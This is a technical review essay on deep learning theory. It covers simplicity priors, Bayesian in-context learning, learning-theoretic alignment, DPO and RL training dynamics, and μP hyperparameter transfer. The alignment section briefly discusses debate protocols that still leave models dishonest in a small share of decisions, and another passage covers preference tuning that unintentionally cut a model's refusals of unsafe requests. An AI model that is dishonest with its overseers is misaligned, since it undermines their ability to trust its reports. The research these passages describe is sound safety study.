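*Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that deep learning succeeds because it performs a tractable search for simple algorithms that are built from reusable parts and explain the data. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius similarly argues that fitting a large function by SGD may crudely approximate Solomonoff induction, provided the function can act roughly like a general-purpose computer with limited resources.

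Some of the evidence comes from inside trained networks. Image classifiers combine edge detectors into shape detectors and shape detectors into object detectors, and networks that learn modular addition do it by combining waves. Other evidence concerns the space of possible weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that in wide networks, disproportionately large regions of weight space compute functions that much narrower networks can also compute. This is close to what Madhow and Wang proved. Small networks can encode small logic circuits, so narrow networks are related to short programs, though not equivalent to them. Because histograms can also approximate any function, the same paper rejects the more popular argument that this ability explains why networks work well.

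Training differs greatly from the ideal. Solomonoff induction puts no limit on how long a program runs, while a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. For example, a short program can print a billion cryptographic pseudorandom bits. Solomonoff induction would predict them almost perfectly after losing at most the program's length in bits, but any practical learner can only guess.

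Gradient descent also can't reach every simple program. A very short program can compute the parity of 31 bits, but a rule that leaves out one of the bits is right only half the time. Almost-correct rules therefore have no lower loss than useless ones, and the gradient provides little information about how to reach the correct rule.

The choice of architecture also matters more for neural networks than the choice of programming language does for Solomonoff induction. No theorem limits how much a change of architecture can alter a network's inductive bias, and switching from a fully connected to a convolutional network alters it a lot. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) expresses doubt that the ideal predictor can explain why deep learning generalizes, arguing that every learning method, including neural networks, needs restrictive assumptions.

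I think the evidence supports a preference for simple functions, which is a weaker claim than that networks approximate Solomonoff induction. The program-search view doesn't yet yield a numerical prediction that an experiment could contradict, and according to the essay that presents it, the work is far from finished.

A more testable approach is to train a network to imitate the ideal. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues did this in 2024, using data from random programs with limited length and running time. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), relaxing those limits while adding data and capacity could lead towards universal prediction, if training optimizes well enough. The training process doesn't have to resemble Solomonoff induction, as long as the trained network's predictions do when it reads a new sequence with its weights fixed.

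### Learning from a prompt

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which is known as in-context learning. Here researchers can often compute the ideal. They choose a family of tasks and generate each training sequence from a task drawn at random. The network sees the data but not the task. For any predictor Q,

expected loss of Q = expected loss of the Bayesian predictor + average KL divergence of Q from it

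Lowering the training loss therefore means moving closer to the Bayesian predictor, on average over the training distribution. That predictor's predictions depend on the prior. If a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, then after ten heads in a row the chance of another is 11/12, or about 92%. If the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, the chance is about 80%.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers with up to 26 million weights on sequences from such families. The total loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower for a model trained on the two-valued coins than for one trained on the uniform coins. The difference between the two Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

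A harder task used 16 symbols, each standing for a pair of values from two independent chains. The code linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers had a loss about 0.14 bits per token higher than a predictor that knew the source. This was slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairing, which had an excess loss of 0.124. Eight-layer models with more training had an excess loss of 0.040, close to the ideal predictor's 0.038.

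Feder and Urbanke also worked out what the Bayesian predictor would do in situations outside ordinary training, then tested the transformers:

| Test | Bayesian prediction, bits | Transformer, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that remains after someone scrambles the symbols' labels | 2.237 | 2.309 |
| Extra loss when both chains change mid-sequence (twice the cost of one change) | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Gain from using the order of tokens, after 64 tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

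In the first two tests, the transformers made the same mistakes as the ideal predictor. A Bayesian predictor whose prior rules out scrambled labels never recovers from them, however long the sequence, and neither did the transformer. The transformers matched the ideal predictor's average loss, but this doesn't show that they calculate a posterior internally.

### When the training tasks run out

The match becomes harder to interpret when training reuses a limited set of tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained an eight-layer transformer to do linear regression in eight dimensions from up to 16 examples. They compared it with two Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor assumes that the task is one of the training tasks, and it has the lowest possible training loss. The generalizing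 predictor allows any task from the Gaussian distribution that produced the training tasks, which makes it equivalent to ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large coefficients.

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it began to behave differently from that predictor. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (about 16,000 to 33,000), training on more sequences per task made the transformer more like the memorizing predictor. Above the threshold, more sequences made it more like the generalizing predictor, and it could solve new tasks almost optimally, though its training loss was slightly higher. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks can't fully explain in-context learning.

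Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same behaviour by adding a preference for simplicity. They treat training as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors. The prior probability of a predictor is proportional to 2^(−K^β), where K is the compressed size of its code and data. After training time t, the log odds in favour of memorizing are

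γt^(1−α)ΔL − (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) ln 2

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The memorizing predictor has to store every task, so its complexity K grows with the number of tasks. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the transformer generalizes. Later, the loss term can overtake it, and the transformer switches to memorizing. With α = 0.5, doubling the complexity term makes the switch happen four times as late in training if ΔL stays the same.

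The formula closely predicted transformers' outputs in three settings, including under training conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used to fit it. For linear regression, the average R² was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. The formula also suggests that the threshold isn't permanent. Wurgaft and colleagues found that models slowly moved towards memorizing even with many tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues saw no such movement after training small models for four times as long. Both observations make sense if the switch to memorizing can take longer than any training run.

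This is some of the best evidence for a simplicity prior in neural networks, but the prior isn't Solomonoff's. The exponent β has to be fitted, and it falls as the network gets wider, so the penalty for complexity depends on the architecture. The model also includes only two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues reasonably say the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. But a suitable prior can make almost any behaviour Bayesian, so calling in-context learning Bayesian is informative only when something other than the behaviour fixes the prior.

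Two different sets of beliefs can also produce the same predictions. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) therefore tried to recover the beliefs themselves. They let a transformer continue a sequence many times and worked out the task from each completed sequence. For a coin that had shown 5 heads in 32 tosses, the share of heads across the continuations closely matched the correct posterior. The switch from memorizing to generalizing appeared in the recovered beliefs too. On unfamiliar regression prompts, however, a model trained on eight tasks matched neither predictor. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the transformer or their method's assumptions caused the mismatch.

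### Testing language models without a known prior

No one knows the prior that a language model should have learned from web text, so researchers test whether its predictions are consistent with each other. Suppose 15 of 50 coin tosses were heads. A Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior gives the next toss a 16/52 chance of heads. If it imagines that toss and treats the result as real, its next prediction becomes 17/53 after heads or 16/53 after tails, but the average, weighted by the probability of each result, is still 16/52. Imagined data shouldn't change a Bayesian's average prediction when the order of the data doesn't matter. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

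Falck, Wang and Holmes tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, 2024). When given 50 coin tosses and asked to generate 25 more, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more common when the models generated 100 tosses. With numbers from a Gaussian distribution, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test in the main experiment. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

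The test is strict over long sequences because a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once within 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short sequences. The test also assumes that the model treats order as irrelevant, but a predictor trained on human writing might reasonably predict patterns in a written list of coin tosses.

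Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *From Drift to Coherence* by having Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. In an example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. But stable probabilities weren't necessarily accurate. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama's accuracy was 78% when it answered directly and 50% when Kim and colleagues used its repeated answers. Starting the list with five independently drawn answers brought accuracy back to 78%. The martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference, since a model that ignored all its previous answers would also satisfy it.

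### Alignment guarantees for ideal learners

Alignment theorists use ideal learners because they can prove things about them. Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) aims for a general mathematical theory of agents that could be used to prove that a particular AI design is aligned. The remaining problem would be to check the proof's assumptions. Kosoy argues that experiments alone can't establish alignment, because without a theory it is hard to know whether results will carry over to new architectures or larger scales.

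The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI predicts with a Solomonoff prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Kosoy lists several reasons why it is only a starting point:

- **Computation.** AIXI is uncomputable, and limiting its programs' running time usually still leaves an intractable problem. The priors that researchers can handle efficiently are too simple to describe the real world.
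- **Traps.** Suppose button A leads to permanent success and button B to permanent failure in one world, and the reverse in another. Whichever button an agent presses first, it fails in one of the worlds and can't learn from the mistake. No agent can guarantee good results in both.
- **A world outside the hypotheses.** A realistic agent can consider only hypotheses that it can afford to simulate, and the true world is probably not among them. The Solomonoff guarantee requires the true source to be in the mixture.

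Acting can also be much harder than predicting. A 20-bit password adds at most about 20 bits to a predictor's total loss, but an agent that has to guess it needs about half a million attempts on average.

Even a good approximation can lose most of an ideal predictor's guarantee. An error of 0.01 bits per symbol adds up to 10,000 bits over a million symbols, ten times the Solomonoff bound of 1,000 bits in the earlier example. A small average error can also include large errors on rare sources. If a network's predictions differ from the ideal's by 0.001 bits on average, they could still differ by as much as 1 bit on a source with a prior probability of one in a thousand. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* develops a theory of such errors, including the worst case for each environment.

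AISI wants guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware of frontier models, rather than for proxies such as Solomonoff inductors. It asks for a computable prior that favours simple hypotheses, under which the time needed to find the best plan grows only polynomially with the hypothesis's description length. Kosoy has proposed candidates, but AISI still lists finding such a prior as an open problem.

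Debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges, has a similar gap. Two models argue, a judge picks the winner, and the proofs show that honesty wins at an equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing its strategy. AISI notes that this guarantee holds only if training converges well enough, and asks whether learning theory can detect when a model has reached a local minimum. There is little reason to assume that ordinary training reaches one. Cai and colleagues found directions of negative curvature throughout their language-model runs, which rules out an exact local minimum at those points. Even reaching a local minimum wouldn't guarantee an equilibrium, because a model might still do better by making a large change to its strategy.

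Some debate protocols guarantee honesty in all but a fraction ε of cases. If ε is 0.1%, a system that makes a million decisions could still be dishonest in a thousand of them, possibly the most important ones. AISI therefore asks how to keep the error rate at ε after deployment, and how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases.

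## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After a language model has learned to predict web text, developers train it further to make it a useful assistant. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning then trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. RL for reasoning mostly uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

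Simon and colleagues describe the standard theoretical setup as having a fixed dataset and random initial weights. Post-training instead starts from weights that already encode a great deal, and in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data.

### Fine-tuning that is nearly linear

Starting from trained weights could make the theory simpler. A pretrained model may need only a small change to do a new task, which could keep training in the lazy regime. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million weights that fills in missing words. They turned 14 classification tasks into fill-in problems. For a film review, for example, the model completes "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible". They then compared fine-tuning with kernel regression, using the NTK at the pretrained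 weights. These are some of the accuracies with 64 examples per class and plain SGD:

| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel came within 10% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. The kernel could score well even if fine-tuning weren't linear, so Malladi and colleagues also checked whether the linearized model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel stayed roughly constant. Eight tasks consistently passed both checks. The thresholds were lenient, and the researchers chose them by hand.

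In their theory, the wording of the prompt matters. If an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the task when given the prompt, the errors that drive fine-tuning shrink with width and training becomes linear. Without prompts, the kernel scored up to 16 percentage points below fine-tuning on tasks where the gap was only 3 with a prompt. Five tasks consistently failed the linearity test: TREC, MPQA (the polarity of short phrases) and three sentence-pair tasks. Malladi and colleagues blame poor prompts. The TREC prompt was just a colon, and putting "Maybe" between two sentences often made the text ungrammatical. This explanation is plausible, but they diagnosed these prompts after seeing the results.

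Developers can also keep fine-tuning closer to linear. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² for moving away from the pretrained weights w₀. With squared loss, the paper's upper bound on how far the weights move is proportional to (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, which never exceeds 1/λ. Without the penalty, this bound grows in proportion to the training time t. However, the paper's bound on the gap between the real and linearized outputs still grows with time, even with the penalty, and too large a penalty can make the model worse at the task.

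### What one update does to other answers

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use a weaker assumption than a constant kernel. They assume only that the relative influence of one training example on others stays fairly stable. After an update on prompt xᵤ, the log-probabilities of the possible answers to another prompt xₒ change by about

Δ log π(y | xₒ) ≈ −η A K G

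G is the gap between the model's current probabilities for xᵤ and the training target. K is the NTK between the two prompts, computed for the model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability, taking into account that probabilities must add up to 1.

During SFT, answers similar to the training answer should therefore become more likely at first, then less likely as G shrinks and the training answer takes up more of the probability. Ren and Sutherland observed this in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion weights. Answers to other training questions kept becoming more likely, even on the wrong prompt, because the model was also trained on those answers directly. This may be why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with material from the answer to another.

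Preference tuning also trains the model to make rejected answers less likely, which can lower the probability of other answers too. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and a gradient step of size 1 on their scores makes the third less likely. The step raises the first score by 0.9 and the second by 0.09, and lowers the third by 0.99. The probabilities become 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%, so the second answer loses about half its probability even though its score rose. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. If the step makes the 90% answer less likely instead, both of the others gain probability. This helps explain why preference tuning tends to work better when the rejected answers come from the model itself, since the model then gives them a reasonable probability.

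They tested the idea with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Over eight passes through the data, almost every answer they tracked became less likely, but the average log-probability of an answer built from the model's own top choice for each token rose from −113 to −63. As a remedy, the theory suggested including the rejected answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) so that they would be more likely when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, models trained this way won 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude, up from about 47% with either judge before DPO.

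### The best policy under a penalty

A model's probabilities over answers are called its policy. RL often maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting policy π₀:

average of r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

This problem has an exact solution. The objective equals β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*), where

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. Suppose one answer starts with probability 0.1 and has reward 1, and another starts with 0.9 and has reward 0. With β = 0.5, their weights are 0.1 × e² = 0.74 and 0.9, so the better answer reaches a probability of about 0.45. With β = 0.1 it reaches more than 0.999.

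The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior. Like the Bayesian model of training, it describes the end result but not how training gets there. It also covers only the penalized objective, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) omits the penalty, as other large-scale runs do. Any policy that gives only correct answers is then optimal, and which one training approaches depends on how the policy changes along the way. If two correct answers start with probabilities of 8% and 2%, a very small penalty keeps their ratio at 4 to 1. With no penalty, the theory in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the more likely answer eventually displaces the other completely.

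### Preferred answers that lose probability

DPO is based on the same optimum. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant, so the model's probabilities can be used to compute a reward. The DPO loss depends only on the difference in this reward between the two answers in a pair, so the loss can fall even as both answers become less likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found large drops in the preferred answer's probability even when they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while the probability of "Yes" rose. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, though much of that probability went to variants such as "yes".

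The cause is geometric. A language model summarizes the text so far as a vector h, and each token's score is the dot product of h and that token's vector. Suppose "No" has the vector (−4, 1), "Never" has (−4, 0) and "Yes" has (4, 2). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h along the difference between their vectors, (0, 1). One unit of movement raises the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Yes" by 2. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, they end at 41%, 3% and 56%. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer.

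Razin and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the pair contained no information about how bad complying would be. In the ideal solution, the highest-reward answers always gain probability, so a policy trained with a reward for refusing should have refused more often.

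Razin and colleagues' theory assumes gradient flow and treats the vectors h as freely adjustable, whereas in a real network they depend on shared weights. Even so, it gave them a useful predictor, a similarity score that they could compute for each pair before training. They tested it by training on groups of 512 pairs from five levels of the score. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, as predicted. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals.

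### Answers too rare to learn from

The ideal policy can greatly increase the probability of a rare answer. With β = 0.1, a correct answer that starts at 0.1% probability should reach 96%. But a common RL method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. At the starting probability, a group of 16 includes that answer only 1.6% of the time. If all 16 answers are wrong, they have equal rewards and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient.

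Correct answers that a model rarely produces are slow to learn, even with exact gradients. If one adjustable score sets the probability p of a correct answer, gradient flow on the average reward gives dp/dt = p²(1 − p)². Raising p to 0.5 then takes 13 units of time from p = 0.1 and about 1,000 from p = 0.001. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which in the same model cuts these times to about 5 and 63. Because the average reward barely changes while p is small, a run stopped at that stage may look finished while the policy is still far from the optimum.

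Cheng and colleagues extend this kind of analysis to several problems at once. Their model uses fixed features and first picks a strategy, then carries it out. Under policy-gradient flow, a change in the log-odds between strategies on one problem carries over to other problems in proportion to how much their features overlap. For instance, if training multiplies the odds of one strategy over another by nine on one problem, it multiplies them by three on a new problem with an overlap of ½. This helps if the strategy works on the new problem and causes forgetting if it doesn't.

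The theory also explains how RL can raise a model's Pass@1 but lower its Pass@N for large N, where Pass@N is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in N attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01. Its Pass@1 is about 26% and its Pass@1024 is almost 100%. If RL changes the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0, Pass@1 rises to 45% but Pass@1024 falls to 50%. Cheng and colleagues often saw this pattern on mathematics tests after training Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%.

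The theory allows for both outcomes, but the comparison with experiments is only qualitative. In an analysis of solutions to 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after. About 13% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy absent from 16 samples of the original model's answers. Those strategies may not be new, since a strategy that the original model uses in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

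### Predicting the course of a run

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance depends on RL compute. They fitted the success rate on held-out problems to

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is compute, R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half the total gain, and B sets the steepness. With B = 2, doubling compute from C_mid raises the gain from 50% to 80% of the maximum. For a model with 8 billion weights, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

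The fitted ceilings show that some training methods level off well below what the model can achieve. The program that generates answers and the one that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same answer. Reducing this mismatch with more precise arithmetic in the final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the variation of about 0.02 between repeated runs. The formula for the ideal policy can't predict this gain because it doesn't account for arithmetic errors.

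Khatri and colleagues chose their curve because it fitted well. Cheng and colleagues derived the same curve and a straight line in log C as approximations to their model's dynamics over a limited range. The derivation assumes a single training prompt and answer-writing skills that have stopped improving. A good straight-line fit is weak evidence for the model, because a straight line approximates any smooth curve over a short enough range. Cheng and colleagues fitted both formulas to 200 steps of training and predicted the next 150. The predictions were good for mathematics and less reliable for coding and planning. One run stayed close to the straight line and the other levelled off, a difference the theory hadn't predicted.

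Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, report that most individual weights change by a roughly constant amount per step during RL. The weights are therefore roughly linear in time, which is different from a network's outputs being linear in its weights. Straight lines fitted most weights' paths with an R² above 0.7, compared with about 0.4 for SFT. Even a random walk with no preferred direction has an average R² of about 0.44, so extrapolating the weights is a stronger test than fitting lines to them. Wang and colleagues matched ordinary RL 6.1 times faster by alternating extrapolation with short stretches of real training. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) presents a related method that finds the main direction of change in each weight matrix and extrapolates along it in a straight line.

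Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noisy rewards, which average out everything except the most common successful patterns. Their theorem shows that GRPO's gradient keeps nearly the same direction, but it assumes that training is lazy. Their experiments cast some doubt on that assumption, because the paths stayed straight even at ten times the learning rate and for weights that changed by more than 5%. The extrapolation is therefore better established than their explanation of why the paths are straight.

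### When the policy changes its own data

AISI's open questions include how to extend theories of training to RL, where the data shift as the policy improves. With fixed prompts and rewards, the average reward is an ordinary function of the weights, so gradient flow still applies if the gradients are exact. But a real run has to estimate the gradient from answers sampled from the current policy.

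Reinforcement learning (RL) creates a feedback loop that supervised training doesn't have. A correct answer with a probability of 10% is missing from 19% of groups of 16 sampled answers. If a few unlucky updates reduce its probability to 1%, it is missing from 85% of groups, and the policy has far fewer chances to recover it. In supervised training, the correct answer returns on the next pass through the data, however low its probability under the model. The noise in RL therefore depends on the policy, and the effects of early bad luck can persist.

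Practical training methods make training depend on its past in further ways. Khatri and colleagues permanently drop prompts that the model answers correctly at least 90% of the time, so the set of prompts changes along with the model. To save time, they also train on answers generated by weights up to eight updates old. A complete theory would have to account for the policy, the remaining prompts and the delay together.

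Analysing one update at a time avoids part of this problem, because the sampled answers are already known. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's approach to GRPO this way, using a score to identify harmful tokens before each update. Predicting the outcome of a long run would still require a model of which answers the policy will produce later.

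## What practice has taken from theory, and the dispute over its value

Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little part in everyday network training. Theory's most cited practical success is a way of choosing hyperparameters. Developers can't afford to train a model with billions of weights fifty times to find the best learning rate, but they can afford fifty runs of a model a hundredth of the size. The best learning rate usually changes with size, but it should stay the same under the scaling rules of μP, which keep a network's features changing by a similar amount at every width.

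### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Adam cancels out the size of each weight's gradient, so a weight moves by about η per update at any width. If the N movements feeding a hidden neuron all push the same way, they change its value by about ηN, so η has to shrink as 1/N:

learning rate at width N = (learning rate at width N₀) × N₀/N

A learning rate of 0.01 tuned at width 256 therefore becomes 0.01 × 256/4,096 = 0.000625 at width 4,096. The embedding layer, a table that turns each token into a list of N numbers, keeps the same rate because it selects a single row for each token and does not sum over the width. The theory gives only the ratio between learning rates, so someone still has to find the 0.01 by trial.

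Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, tested the rules. With a standard setup, the best learning rate for a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. Under μP it hardly moved. They then tuned small transformers and copied the settings to much larger ones:

| Large model | Weights in the small model | Loss with the original settings | Loss with transferred settings |
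|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (110 million weights) | 13 million | 1.995 | 1.970 |
| BERT-large (350 million) | 13 million | 1.731 | 1.683 |
| GPT-3 (6.7 billion) | 40 million | 2.03 | 1.98 |

Tuning for both BERT models together took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. For GPT-3, tuning took 7% of the compute of the full training run. When Yang and colleagues copied settings to the BERT models without μP, training diverged.

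The paper reports two flaws in its GPT-3 comparison. The run with the original settings mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the run with the transferred settings used more precise arithmetic. Some of the improvement may come from these differences.

A smaller experiment on translation gives a cleaner comparison. Yang and colleagues repeated the whole search 25 times, using the same compute for either 5 trials of the full model or 64 trials of a model a quarter as wide. The median translation score was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with transfer. Transfer was also more reliable, with a 25th-percentile score of 35.27, compared with 33.62 for direct tuning.

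The method doesn't cover every hyperparameter. For example, Yang and colleagues don't expect the right amount of dropout to transfer, because it depends on the size of the dataset as well as the model.

### What developers report using

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several language models with published methods that were trained using variants of μP, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. The evidence for the best-known commercial models is weaker. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and Grok-2's configuration files suggest that it used μP. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a μP paper that OpenAI staff co-wrote, but the citation doesn't show that OpenAI used the method.

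μP has also become a routine tool for comparing designs. In *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026), the researchers tuned each of their architectures at 0.5 million weights and then checked that the best learning rate stayed the same in larger versions.

### Deeper models and models with many experts

Models can be made deeper as well as wider, but theorists disagreed about whether to scale each layer's contribution by 1/depth or 1/√depth. Greg Yang and other co-authors favoured 1/√depth and argued that hyperparameters couldn't truly transfer across depth under any such scaling. Bordelon and colleagues found that 1/depth allowed better learning in very deep networks.

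Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared the two on transformers with 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate stayed the same across depths only with 1/depth. They also trained models of up to 1.9 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight. At the largest size, the 1/depth version used 11.8% less compute than plain μP when each had its best shape, and 34.4% less when both had 179 layers.

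The experiment is good evidence for one theoretical limit over another, but Dey and colleagues came up with part of the explanation after seeing which scaling worked. They proposed that hyperparameters transfer when every layer stays out of the lazy regime.

Without a depth correction, μP can fail on deeper models. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that on ImageNet, settings tuned on other data transferred well to wider models but not to a much deeper one. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) gives μP rules for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The rules assume a fixed number of experts, though the paper cites experiments in which settings also transferred when that number changed. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) still calls reliable transfer an open problem for models with more than about 128 experts.

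### What successful transfer confirms

The derivation of μP assumes that the number of training steps and the dataset size stay fixed while the width goes to infinity. In practice, developers increase all three. If they keep the number of tokens per weight and the batch size fixed, doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of steps. The derivation also assumes that each update lines up with the inputs it acts on, which is why the N movements add up to ηN instead of partly cancelling.

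Kosson and colleagues measured this alignment in LLaMA-style models and found that the assumption held only briefly at the start of training. One reason is batch size, because for any given example, an update combines that example's own contribution with random interference from every other example in the batch. If the examples were unrelated, the interference would be larger than the example's own contribution by a factor of about √(B/N) for a batch of B tokens and a network of width N. With their batch of about a million tokens and a width of 2,048, this factor is about 23.

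This changes how the learning rate should depend on width. Suppose a model is made 16 times wider. Under μP's assumption, a given percentage change in the weights then has four times the effect on the features, so the updates should be a quarter as large relative to the weights. Kosson and colleagues found that after the early phase of training the effect was about the same at both widths, so the relative size of the updates should be the same too.

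Weight decay can bring this about, because the relative size of AdamW's updates settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the strength of the decay. μP divides η by 16, so if λ stays the same, the updates end up a quarter as large. In the 1-billion-weight runs on 20 billion tokens, the learning rate transferred poorly with λ unchanged, but it transferred well when λ was multiplied by 16, which makes the updates settle at the same size at both widths.

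On this account, μP's lower learning rate matters mainly at the start of training, when it acts as an extra warmup. Kosson and colleagues could largely replace it with an explicit exponential warmup, although that warmup needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. An ordinary linear warmup worked less well, even when it lasted half the run. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites other research that also found μP effective mainly early in training unless developers adjust the weight decay.

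Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, instead attributed nearly all of μP's advantage to its faster learning rate for the embedding layer. They trained transformers with all 16 combinations of four differences between μP and a standard setup, at widths from 128 to 2,048. Adding only the faster embedding learning rate to the standard setup gave equally good transfer. Some combinations transferred well without weight decay, and adding weight decay did not fix the unstable ones. They used one random seed for each configuration, so small differences between combinations may be noise.

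This result is less damaging to the theory than it may seem. The standard setup in the comparison already divided the hidden layers' learning rate by the width, so the experiment didn't test that rule. Yang and colleagues had also warned in 2022 that lowering a learning rate shared by every layer would leave the embeddings of wide models almost untrained. But neither they nor Kalra and Barkeshli expected slow-learning embeddings to make training unstable.

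Other measurements count against the theory's details. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, found that every scheme they tried could do better with a separate learning rate for each layer, scaled suitably with width, than with a single learning rate. In many settings, the alignment assumption would have ruled out the best choice. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, found that when all layers share one learning rate, its best value falls much more slowly with width than infinite-width theory predicts.

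Transfer is useful only if the small model is wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's, but narrow enough for its loss to be much worse, since otherwise nobody would need the large one. Yang and colleagues found that such widths exist but couldn't explain why, as width grows, the best learning rate settles so much sooner than the loss. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Soufiane Hayou with the first formal proof of transfer across width, which covers only linear networks.

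I think successful transfer is good evidence for μP's principle that updates should change the features by a similar amount at every width. It is much weaker evidence that practical networks behave like the infinite-width limit from which theorists derived the rules, because something else seems to keep the updates in proportion for most of training.
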